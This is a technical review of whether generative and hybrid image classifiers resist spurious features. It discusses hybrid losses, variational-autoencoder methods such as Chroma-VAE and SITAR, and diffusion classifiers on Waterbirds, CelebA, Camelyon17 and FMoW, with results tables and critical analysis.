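Suppose a core feature always matches the label and a spurious one matches it 90% of the time. Both take values near +1 or −1, with the same amount of noise. The inputs form four clusters, two large ones where the features agree and two small ones where they disagree. Swapping the two features leaves p(x) unchanged, so even a perfect model of p(x) can't show which feature is core. Only the labels can show this, and the labels in the two small clusters are the most informative.

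A fully generative classifier has an advantage here because p(x|y) is not symmetrical between the core and spurious features. Within a class, the core feature hardly varies, while the spurious feature falls on the other class's side 10% of the time. The term log p(x) does not contain this information.

### Counting the bits

Even when a generative term is useful, it is hard to know how much weight to give it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If a density model uses 3 bits per value, encoding the image takes about 9,200 bits. Encoding a label with ten possible values takes at most 3.3 bits.

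When the generative and classification terms have equal weights, improving the model of the pixels by 0.01 bits per value reduces the loss by 31 bits, nine times as much as predicting every label perfectly. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce the total loss more by modelling textures slightly better than by learning the labels.

Dividing the generative term by about 2,800 would make the two losses equal at the start, but it wouldn't give them equal influence during training. Much of the 9,200 bits is detail that no model could predict, and the gradient depends on the part of each loss that can still be reduced. Once the label loss is close to zero, even a generative term with a tiny weight may supply most of the gradient.

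Druck and colleagues ran into the same problem with text. They warn that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 wouldn't give the label term 60% of the influence, because the two terms differ in scale and cover different numbers of examples. They fixed the generative weight at 1 and tried label weights from 100 to 10 million.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2020) shows that a nearly perfect density model can be a poor classifier, because getting the label wrong adds few bits to the total. For example, a model could describe the images perfectly but give the correct label a probability of 9% and each of the nine wrong labels about 10.1%. It would misclassify every image, yet it would need only 3.5 bits more per image than a model that is always certain of the correct label, an increase of less than 0.04% of the total bits.

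Fully generative classifiers also have this problem, because the differences between p(x|y) for different labels are equally small compared with the loss from modelling the pixels. Fetaya and colleagues trained such models to resist adversarial changes to handwritten digits, but the resistance did not carry over to CIFAR-10. They attribute the failure to the likelihood objective. They tested altered, ambiguous and mislabelled images, but not spurious features.

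The bit count also affects which features a generative term encourages a network to learn. If a background fills three-quarters of a photograph and is as detailed as the rest, it accounts for about three-quarters of the bits. A bird's beak may identify the species but accounts for very few of them. The term therefore rewards features for how many pixels they help to predict, whether or not they are reliably related to the label.

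### Using the generative objective first

Developers can avoid choosing a weight for the generative term by training on the inputs first and the labels afterwards. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) compared networks trained this way with networks that started from random weights. At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks had a lower test loss. However, pre-training made networks with small layers worse, possibly because they had too few units to spare for features that helped model the inputs but not predict the label.

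Erhan and colleagues concluded that pre-training acts mainly as a regulariser. It sets a starting point that limits which solutions later training can reach. An ordinary penalty on large weights matters less as the data grow, but pre-training still helped after millions of digit images.

These experiments measured ordinary test error, mostly on handwritten digits. A lower test error doesn't mean that a network has stopped using spurious features, because regularisation can reduce reliance on chance patterns without affecting population patterns, as the stronger weight penalty did on CelebA.

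### Deep hybrid models

Coupling two sets of parameters by the distance between them works badly for neural networks, because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Ohtsubo, Matsukawa and Suzuki therefore went back to a weighted blend in *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification with Deep Invertible Hybrid Models* (2021).

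Their network converts each image into a code from which it can recover the image exactly, so they can calculate p(x). To classify an image, they compare its code with the average code of each class. The classifier has no parameters of its own, so the generative term affects everything that determines the label. They found that an intermediate weight on the generative term worked best for recognising new classes from a few examples, but they didn't design the task to test for spurious features.

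Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Deep Hybrid Models*, instead connected two networks through a shared code z. An encoder produces z from the image, a decoder models the image using z, and a classifier predicts the label from z and the image together. If q(z|x) is the probability that the encoder gives to a code, one version of the training maximises the average of this quantity over the encoder's codes:

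log [p(x, z) / q(z|x)] + γ log p(y|x, z)

The average of the first term is a lower bound on log p(x), as in a variational autoencoder, and γ sets the weight of the label.

The classifier also receives the image directly, so it can predict the label without using the code z. By Minka's argument, the generative term can't directly change any weights on this direct route. Kuleshov and Ermon say the benefit is largest when the classifier relies heavily on z, and they mention other researchers' results suggesting that it may be better to leave out the direct route.

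On handwritten digits, the generative term reduced the test error from about 0.8% to between 0.5% and 0.6%. On photographs of house numbers, it raised accuracy from 92.12% to 92.73%. The network without the term quickly reached zero training error on the digits, while the network with it stayed above zero for most of training. According to the gradient starvation account, the remaining error would leave more signal for learning additional features, though Kuleshov and Ermon didn't examine which features the network learned.

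Raising the label weight from 1 to 100,000 hardly changed the results. This is surprising, since at the largest weight the generative term should be negligible at first. The term may have become important only after the label loss had almost disappeared.

They also tested training with few labels, combining a different generative objective with an existing penalty that makes a classifier's predictions more stable. With 1,000 labelled images of house numbers, the error was 4.45%, compared with 5.45% for the published method using the penalty alone. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the combined method had a higher error, 19.34% compared with 16.55%. All these tests measured ordinary accuracy, not whether the generative term reduced reliance on a spurious feature.

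### A diffusion model as a regulariser

Researchers can also use a generative model that someone else has trained. *Diffusion-based Generative Regularization for Supervised Discriminative Learning* (Asakura, Inoue and Shinoda, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and Stable Diffusion uses a text description to guide this process.

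The method replaces Stable Diffusion's text description with the output of an image encoder that is being trained as part of a classifier. Stable Diffusion then predicts the noise added to a training image. Stable Diffusion's weights stay fixed, but the prediction error passes back through the model to update the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to describe the image in a way that helps Stable Diffusion reconstruct it. This satisfies the shared-parameter condition, because the label prediction depends on the same encoder.

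A second version of the loss also used the label. A separate, fixed classifier predicted the label from the cleaned-up image, and the encoder learned to make that prediction correct.

The researchers trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested on ImageNet's validation set, a newer set of similar photographs (ImageNet-V2), a set of sketches, and a set of artistic versions of the objects (ImageNet-R). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

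| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss only | 81.8 | 70.4 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| With noise-prediction loss | 82.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| With label-based loss | 82.2 | 71.0 | 33.2 | 31.8 |
| Label loss only, with generated images added | 81.9 | 70.8 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The noise-prediction loss is the closer of the two to a pure generative term. It improved accuracy slightly on photographs but reduced it by one point on sketches. Asakura and colleagues suggest that predicting noise can make the encoder fit the training images too closely. That would make sense if the encoder learned more about colour and texture, which help reconstruct a photograph but are mostly missing from a sketch.

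The label-based loss improved all four results. Adding images generated by Stable Diffusion to the training data did too, and the gains on sketches and ImageNet-R were almost the same. Some of the benefit may therefore come from what Stable Diffusion had learned from its own much larger training set. The differences are small, and the results table includes no measure of variation between runs.

Sketches and artistic versions are genuine out-of-distribution tests, so these results are stronger evidence than those on the house numbers. But no particular feature is known to be spurious in them, and the researchers didn't measure worst-group accuracy. A classifier could gain a point of accuracy on sketches and still depend on the background in images that have one.

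### Generative Cross-Entropy

The loss proposed by Zhan and colleagues needs no generative model at all. They start from the objective of a fully generative classifier and rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

−log p(x|y) = −log p(y|x) + log p(y) − log p(x)

An ordinary discriminative network supplies p(y|x). To estimate p(y), they average the network's predictions over the batch, which is the group of examples used in one training step. They treat p(x) as the true distribution of images, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it drops out of the training objective. Apart from a constant, what remains is:

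loss = −log p(y|x) + log p̄(y)

Here p̄(y) is the average probability that the network gives to label y across the batch. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second corrects for how often the network predicts each class. If a network doubled the probability of "cat" for every image, the changes in the two parts would cancel. So raising the probability of a class across the whole batch doesn't reduce the loss, but separating cats from other images does.

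Zhan and colleagues describe the batch average as the way p(x) enters the objective, which is true in the sense that the average covers a sample of inputs. But cross-entropy also uses a sample of inputs, and it never requires the network to predict a pixel or assign a probability to an image. A hybrid objective does require the network to produce p(x), so the generative term can change what the network represents.

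Zhan and colleagues tested the new loss with little data by training two kinds of network from scratch on 2,000 or 5,000 images from three datasets, repeating each run five times. The new loss gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy and four other losses in all 12 comparisons. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.6%, and with 5,000 it rose from 84.1% to 85.2%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, where the other network went from 14.9% to 24.4%.

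The researchers motivate their loss with Ng and Jordan's result that generative classifiers can need fewer examples. However, that result depends on a simple model of the inputs, such as the independence assumption in naive Bayes, and their method has no such model. The gains more likely come from the batch average, which discourages general overconfidence. On a 100-class dataset with 5,000 training images, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 23.0 to 13.2 percentage points.

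Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 was less confident about images of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Their loss improved this too, but they did not test for reliance on a spurious feature. Recognising that an image is unfamiliar is different from correctly labelling an image with a spurious feature that is associated with another class.

The loss depends on the inputs only through the network's predictions. Two networks that gave the same probabilities for every training photograph would have the same loss, even if one used hair and the other used gender. The losses that Puli and colleagues used to control margins also depend on the inputs only through the predictions, and they raised worst-group accuracy, so this loss might too. But any gain would come from changing the network's confidence rather than from modelling the photographs.

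With unlimited data, even that gain would disappear. Zhan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their loss would then be minimized when the network's predictions equal the true p(y|x), which also minimizes ordinary cross-entropy. If few men in the population are blond, the true p(y|x) for a photograph with ambiguous hair still depends on the person's gender.

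## A variational autoencoder classifier on coloured digits, faces and chest X-rays

Most researchers who built hybrid networks measured only ordinary accuracy. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested whether such a network relies on a spurious feature. They built a hybrid classifier from a variational autoencoder and trained it on images in which colour was a shortcut. The hybrid followed colour at least as closely as an ordinary classifier did, and they concluded that a generative model alone isn't enough to prevent shortcut learning.

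### The autoencoder and the hybrid loss

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the code is slightly random. For each number in it, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training minimises:

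reconstruction error + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The second part is a penalty for storing information in the code. It is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, in which case the code carries no information about the image. Recording a digit's colour as +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds about 1.25 to the penalty. Storing a fact therefore lowers the sum of the two parts only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. With the right scaling, the sum is an upper bound on −log p(x), apart from a constant, so minimising it trains a generative model even though p(x) is too hard to calculate.

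To get a classifier, Yang and colleagues also predict the label from the code, z:

loss = reconstruction error + code charge − λ log p(y|z)

Here λ scales the label term. The decoder and the label predictor take the same code as input, so both parts of the loss train the encoder, but the reconstruction error doesn't affect the label predictor's weights.

### Coloured digits

The coloured-digit task is nearly the same as the one Pezeshki and colleagues used to test spectral decoupling, and a quarter of the labels are again wrong. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the reversed test. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test, along with the accuracy two simple rules would achieve.

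| Classifier | Accuracy on the reversed test |
|---|---|
| Rule that follows shape only | 75% |
| Rule that follows colour only | 10% |
| Ordinary classifier | 17.8% |
| Hybrid | 13.2% |
| Classifier on the code of a separately trained autoencoder | 11.4% |

All three trained classifiers come close to following the colour rule. If the ordinary classifier followed shape on a random part of the images and colour on the rest, its score of 17.8% would mean that it followed shape on about 12% of them. The same calculation gives 5% for the hybrid and 2% for the classifier on the separate autoencoder. Random mistakes would also raise these scores, because when a classifier that follows colour misapplies the colour rule, its answer is usually correct on this test. The hybrid's lower score may therefore mean only that it applied the colour rule more consistently.

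The decoder needs a digit's shape and colour to redraw it, so a well-trained autoencoder encodes both. Suppose the code records each perfectly. On the training data, the best label predictor adds or subtracts log 9 = 2.2 for colour and log 3 = 1.1 for shape in the log-odds of the label. Its prediction therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, and the classifier scores 10% on the reversed test. A better autoencoder can't raise this score, because the code in this example is already perfect.

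This also limits what the experiment can show, as it did for spectral decoupling. A method could remove the reliance on shortcuts that comes from memorising exceptions and still fail this test. The result is strong evidence against the idea that modelling the whole image makes a classifier prefer core features, but weaker evidence about tasks where the core feature is more reliable.

### Features that a network has but doesn't use

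Ordinary classifiers can also learn a core feature without using it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with all the minority examples removed, so that the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on the normal test images was 38.4%. The same network got 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it could recognise the birds, but the background had outweighed them in its predictions.

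That network had started from weights trained on a large set of photographs, so its features for birds may have come from there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar without pre-training, using pairs of stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit in the top half always matched the label during training, every network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. To test whether the networks had still learned about the lower half, they froze each one and fitted logistic regression to its last layer of features, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. Blanking out the digit would have been a less clean test, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0. The regression recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the lower half was another digit or an item of clothing.

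It worked less well when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit matched the label in every training image. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, the photograph became readable too.

If ordinary training usually preserves the core feature, a reconstruction loss mostly supplies information the network already has. It is most likely to add information in cases like the cars and trucks, but even there, something would still have to make the label predictor use the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by retraining the last layer on a small set of images in which the groups were equally common. This requires someone to know the spurious feature and collect such a set.

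### One generative model per class

The hybrid's generative term doesn't contain the label, so a fully generative classifier needn't fail too. Yang and colleagues also tested one, on photographs of faces with an artificial blue patch as the shortcut. They trained class-conditional autoencoders and gave each image the label under which it was more probable. When they reversed the relation between patch and label, accuracy was 3.95%.

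A rough calculation shows how a patch can dominate such a comparison. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels contains 300 colour values. Suppose the patch was very rare in the training images for one class, and the model for that class predicts each value with an error of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model assumes errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, each value lowers the log probability by 0.5, and the patch lowers it by 150 in total. The face would have to be about 10^65 times more probable under that class to make up for this.

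An ideal model would be less extreme if the patch sometimes appeared with the other label. It would learn how often that happened and penalise the combination only according to its rarity. A simple autoencoder may not learn this frequency well, which is one reason the result might not carry over to better models. Li and colleagues later got much better results from class-conditional diffusion models and from models that predict text one token at a time.

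### Chroma-VAE

Yang and colleagues noticed that their autoencoder tended to store the shortcut using very little information, and they based a fix, Chroma-VAE, on this. It divides the code into a small part and a large part. The decoder uses both parts, but the label predictor uses only the small one. After training, the developer discards the small part and its label predictor, then trains a new classifier on the large part.

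The label loss pushes the small part of the latent code to hold whatever predicts the label most easily, which in the coloured digits is colour. Since the decoder can get the colour from the small part, storing it again in the large part would increase the penalty on the code without improving the reconstruction. The large part should therefore hold mostly shape.

The new classifier used k-nearest neighbours, which finds the training images with the most similar codes and takes a vote among their labels. It scored 72.4% on the reversed test, close to the 75% limit. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in distribution, where a classifier that follows colour gets 90% and one that ignores it can again get at most 75%.

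On CelebA, the method predicted hair colour with an average accuracy of 82.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 54.4%. When it predicted whether annotators had marked a face as attractive, with smiling as the shortcut, the figures were 66.9% and 53.1%. The paper also reports gains on paired images, which join an easy picture to a harder one, and on chest X-rays, though the method lowered average accuracy on the X-rays.

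The worst-group figures for faces are less impressive than they look. A classifier that follows a shortcut can score far below 50% on the examples where the shortcut is wrong, while random guessing scores 50% on every group. Losing information about the label can therefore raise worst-group accuracy substantially, even if the classifier learns nothing about hair. The hair classifier's average of 82.0% suggests that it had learned something useful, but the evidence is weaker for attractiveness. The 72.4% on the digits is too high for lost information to explain.

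### A shortcut that only shrinks

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, found that Chroma-VAE lost most of its robustness when they replaced nearest neighbours with logistic regression or a small neural network as the final classifier. They attribute this to the large part of the code still containing the shortcut, but on a smaller scale.

Suppose the large part records shape as +1 or −1 and colour as +0.1 or −0.1, both with very little noise. Two digits that differ only in colour are 0.2 apart. Ordinary differences in handwriting easily exceed that, so an image's nearest neighbours include both colours but mostly share its shape, and their vote follows shape. Logistic regression can compensate for the small scale of the colour number by giving it a weight of 22 and the shape number a weight of 1.1, which restores the original contributions of 2.2 and 1.1. It then relies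 on colour again and scores 10%.

If this is right, the 72.4% comes from combining a shrunken shortcut with a classifier that is sensitive to scale. That can still be useful in practice, but the split would not have removed the shortcut from the code, and a developer who used a more flexible classifier on that code would probably lose the benefit.

Pal and colleagues also compared Chroma-VAE with their own method, SITAR. It trains an autoencoder and a classifier together and adds random noise to the numbers in the autoencoder's code, with more noise in those that correlate more strongly with the label. The classifier has to give nearly the same answer with and without the noise, so it learns to depend less on the noisier numbers. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first three tasks. For the last task, finding tumours in tissue slides, it gives accuracy at two hospitals that supplied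 no training data.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |
| Tissue slides | 81.6% | 74.5% | 83.3% |

For the first three tasks, all minority examples were removed from the training data, which makes the shortcut a perfect predictor. Chroma-VAE's CelebA figures are identical to the original ones and show no variation between runs, so Pal and colleagues probably copied them. The Waterbirds and tissue results are new, and Chroma-VAE did worse than an ordinary classifier on both.

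The Chroma-VAE paper attributes the Waterbirds result to the background, which is spread over the whole picture and is hard to confine to a small part of the code. The average accuracy, 70.5% for Chroma-VAE and 56.8% for the ordinary classifier, suggests another explanation. A classifier that followed the background completely would average 50% on this test set, while one that called every bird a landbird would average 78% and get every waterbird wrong. Chroma-VAE's fairly high average and very low worst-group accuracy look more like the second case. Landbirds made up 77% of the training images, so a vote among neighbours would often choose landbird if the code held little information about the birds.

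The results on tissue slides support the same conclusion. Chroma-VAE was 82.6% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary classifier, so it had lost information that was useful even when the hospitals stayed the same.

### When the core feature is the easy one

Chroma-VAE has no information about which feature is spurious, so it relies on the shortcut being the simplest feature that predicts the label. If the core feature is simpler, the small part of the code captures that instead. The developer then discards that part and trains the final classifier on the rest of the code, which may include the shortcut. The developer can also discard the core feature this way when there is no shortcut.

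SITAR relies on a similar assumption, which modestly lowers its accuracy when colour carries no information about the label. On coloured digits of this kind, its in-distribution accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary classifier. When colour matched the label in every training image, SITAR still scored 70.3% on the reversed test, while the ordinary classifier scored zero.

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, argue that a person has to decide whether a correlation is valid, because that depends on knowledge that isn't in the dataset. They train an autoencoder without labels and rank the numbers in its latent code by how well each one predicts the label. Then they vary one number at a time and show a person the images the decoder produces. In a set of chest X-rays used to detect COVID-19, one highly predictive number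 controlled how close the patient was to the scanner. In photographs of lemons sorted by quality, another controlled the zoom, which predicted quality because bad lemons tended to appear in close-up.

They found a shortcut in all six of their datasets, always among the three most predictive numbers. On CelebA, gender ranked third of 32, so a program that automatically discarded the top number would have removed something else and kept gender. Pal and colleagues found that gender ranked first in their own CelebA autoencoder, which suggests that the ranking can change from one model or training set to another.

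### What reconstruction leaves out

The final classifier can use only the information the autoencoder stored to reconstruct the image. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how well this information matches what a classifier needs. They ranked the directions in which pixels vary across small photographs from Tiny ImageNet by their variance. A network reached 45% accuracy using only the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the variation, and 55% using only the lowest-variance directions, which account for 20%, even though the images in the second case are much poorer copies of the originals.

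An autoencoder trained on squared pixel error learns the high-variance directions first, because they reduce the error fastest. It learns the directions that help most with classification last, and only if training continues for long enough. It can therefore reconstruct images well without learning a useful code. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, models with the same reconstruction error had classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%.

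The mismatch also depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun found that for pictures without a background, reconstruction and classification needed mostly the same information, even when the code was only a fifth the size of the image. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer distinctions between classes increased the mismatch. Handwritten digits on a plain background are close to the best case for Chroma-VAE. In an X-ray or a tissue slide, the sign of disease may be a faint texture that barely affects the pixel error, which could explain the lost accuracy on both.

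One way around this is to model the features of a pre-trained network instead of pixels. When Pal and colleagues did this with SITAR, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.3%, compared with 31.0% from pixels. The training data for this version also included the minority examples, so the better features account for only some of the difference.

### Splitting the code without a decoder

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* groups Chroma-VAE with other methods that split a code into a shortcut part and a remainder. Some of these methods don't need a generative model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several that have no decoder but use a label for the spurious feature in every training image. One half of the code predicts the diagnosis, the other half predicts the spurious feature,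 and training penalises information shared between the two halves.

In their chest X-ray task, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images and 5% of the reversed test images. They measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50%. They also checked how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the patient's sex from the diagnosis half of the code.

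| Training | Ranking score on the reversed test | Sex read from the diagnosis half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 85% |
| Rare combinations repeated until all are equally common | 84% | 67% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 49% | 76% |
| Distance-correlation penalty and repetition | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 85% | 52% |

With the mutual-information penalty, the split worked on X-rays without any reconstruction, and the score on the original test images rose from 79% to 88%. This makes it less likely that Chroma-VAE lost accuracy on X-rays because it split the code, and more likely that the cause was the reconstruction or the guess about which feature to remove. But repeating the rare examples did almost as well here, and a developer who has the labels needed for the penalty can do that too.

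Repetition also left the patient's sex fairly easy to predict from the diagnosis half, with little harm to the diagnosis. The contrast was sharper for thin and thick handwritten digits, where line thickness was the spurious feature. Repeating the rare combinations raised the score on the reversed test from 88% to 97%, but it also raised the accuracy of nearest neighbours at predicting thickness from the digit half, from 80% to 84%. The classifier relied less on thickness, even though its code contained at least as much information about it.

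## Diffusion classifiers on image benchmarks with spurious features

The class-conditional autoencoders that scored 3.95% on faces with a reversed blue patch were crude models of photographs. Diffusion models are much better ones, and they can classify images by the same rule, picking the label under which the image is most probable.

### How a diffusion model assigns a label

A diffusion model learns to separate an image from noise. In each training step, the software takes an image x, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

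xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The noise level t runs from 1 to 1,000. As t increases, aₜ falls from close to 1, where the image is almost intact, to close to 0, where hardly any of it remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the label, and predicts ε. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction.

The label helps because the noise hides part of the image. If noise covers the hair in a portrait, a network that knows the person is blond can guess that the hair was light, and can then estimate the noise more accurately. To classify a new photograph, the software goes through these steps:

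1. Add random noise to the photograph at some noise level.
2. Have the network predict that noise once under each candidate label.
3. Record the squared error for each label.
4. Repeat with new noise, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

With the right weight on each noise level, the negative of the average error is a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant shared by all labels. The classifier uses this bound because calculating the exact probability takes too much computation. Choosing the label with the lowest error also treats all labels as equally common, which matters for one of the results below.

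Two papers proposed the method in March 2023. In one, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that the error varies so much between draws of noise that even thousands of draws per label may not be enough to tell two labels apart. But the difference in error between two labels on the same draw varies much less, so they test every label on the same noisy copies of the image.

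Using the same noise draws for every label can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. As a hypothetical example, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 10 across draws, and the correct label lowers it by 0.1 on average. With separate noise for each label, it takes about 80,000 draws per label before that difference is twice its standard error. If the labels share draws and the difference between their errors on each draw has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 100.

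*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) reports that sharing noise reduced computation on CIFAR-100 by a factor of roughly 100. Dropping labels that were clearly scoring worse than others reduced it by another factor of 8 to 10.

They also found that a good image generator can be a poor classifier. A class-conditional model is useful for classification only to the extent that its predictions depend on the label. Their model, Google's Imagen, generates a 64-by-64-pixel image and then enlarges it with two further networks. The enlarging networks classified badly because they already receive the small image and the text changes their predictions very little.

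Accuracy also depends on how the noise levels are weighted. One of the models that Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested got 71.6% on ImageNet with the weights that give the proper bound, and 77.5% with equal weights. The proper bound puts most of its weight on low noise levels, where the main shapes are already visible and only fine detail is left to predict. Equal weights therefore reduce the influence of fine detail. This may ease the problem Fetaya and colleagues identified, that the bits needed to describe pixels far outnumber those that depend on the label. Because the best version of the method uses equal weights, it does not strictly apply Bayes' rule to a density.

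### First signs of robustness on ImageNet

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues compared a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet with discriminative networks trained on the same photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ordinary network, ResNet-50, had misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the higher-resolution diffusion model and three of the seven discriminative networks.

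| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20.8 | 30.2 |
| ObjectNet | 36.4 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 33.9 |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier had an effective robustness of 15 to 25 points. Earlier work had found no meaningful effective robustness in hundreds of discriminative networks trained without extra data. However, as the researchers acknowledge, how ImageNet-A was built favours any model whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's. The diffusion classifier showed no such gain on ImageNet-V2, and on ObjectNet it did worse than ResNet-50 despite being more accurate on ImageNet.

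Another of their experiments compared two classifiers built on the same diffusion model, so it bears more directly on the difference between what a network represents and how it classifies images. They used Stable Diffusion as a generative classifier by giving it a short text for each class, with no training on labelled examples. They also trained a discriminative classifier on Stable Diffusion's internal features, using each dataset's labels. The discriminative classifier scored 56.6% on ImageNet but lost most of its accuracy when the setting changed, scoring 10.2% on ObjectNet. The generative classifier scored 61.4% on ImageNet and 43.4% on ObjectNet.

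The comparison is confounded because the generative classifier relied on what Stable Diffusion had learned from captions, while the discriminative classifier had to learn its classes from the training set. The discriminative classifier also did better on two of the eight datasets, one that required telling apart types of aircraft and one that required telling apart species of flower.

### Four benchmarks, trained from scratch

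None of these tests isolates a known spurious feature. Alexander Li and two other researchers addressed this gap in the 2025 paper that also contains the Gaussian experiments, training diffusion classifiers on four image datasets. The first two were Waterbirds and CelebA. The third, Camelyon17, consists of tissue slides that may contain a tumour. Its training slides come from three hospitals and its test slides from a fourth, where staining and sample collection can differ. The fourth, FMoW, consists of satellite images to be classified by what they show, such as an airport or a school. Its test images come from a different period than its training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst.

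They trained every classifier from scratch, so that no method could benefit from a better pre-training set. They also assumed that a developer wouldn't know which feature was spurious, and chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on in-distribution validation data, counting each class equally. The diffusion models used the default settings for image generation. For the discriminative networks, they tried three sizes of ResNet, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay.

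They compared the diffusion classifier with ordinary training and three remedies:

- Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased, and uses its mistakes to decide which examples a second network should concentrate on.
- Just Train Twice trains a network for a few epochs, then repeats the examples with high loss when it trains a second one.
- Class balancing makes each label equally common in training.

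Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy under the shift, both in per cent. The second figure is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy in the worst region for FMoW.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
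| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |

The diffusion classifier has the highest score under the shift on all four datasets. How much that means varies a lot between them.

The 47-point gain on Waterbirds is the most striking, but the ordinary network did badly there even on images with the training mix of birds and backgrounds. It classified 88.8% of them correctly, while a rule that used only the background would get about 95%. So it hadn't fully learned even the background shortcut, probably because 4,795 photographs are too few to train a ResNet from scratch. The diffusion classifier got 96.8%, which is more than the background alone can give, so it must have used the birds. Part of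 its advantage is that it learned more from a small dataset. Ng and Jordan described this benefit, but proved it only for a much simpler model.

On CelebA, class balancing nearly matched the diffusion classifier, with 68.9% accuracy on blond men against 69.4%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the difference is about one photograph. The balanced network was also 2.9 points more accurate in distribution. Most of the diffusion classifier's gain over ordinary training may come from the same source as the balanced network's. An ordinary network learns that blond people are rare and favours "not blond" when uncertain, so it misclassifies more blond men. The diffusion classifier picks the class with the lowest error, regardless of how rare that class is.

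The Camelyon17 result is stronger evidence for the diffusion classifier, because class balancing made no difference there and the diffusion classifier cut the error at the new hospital from 21.7% to 9.2%. On FMoW, the diffusion classifier led the best alternative, Just Train Twice, by 4 points. Just Train Twice reached 31.8%.

### Above the line, or further along it

Li and colleagues plotted accuracy under the shift against in-distribution accuracy for many trained models. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the diffusion classifiers were more accurate than the discriminative networks both in distribution and under the shift, but they lay on the same line. They therefore showed no effective robustness on these two datasets, since their accuracy under the shift was what one would expect from a discriminative network with the same in-distribution accuracy.

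On CelebA, the diffusion classifiers were above the line. They may also have been above it on Camelyon17, but the results were too noisy to be sure. (The text dataset, CivilComments, also showed effective robustness.) The same pattern appeared on Living-17 and Entity-30, where the test images show different subtypes of each class from those in training, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. The discriminative results for those two datasets came from an earlier paper and covered some networks trained with stronger data augmentation or adversarial training.

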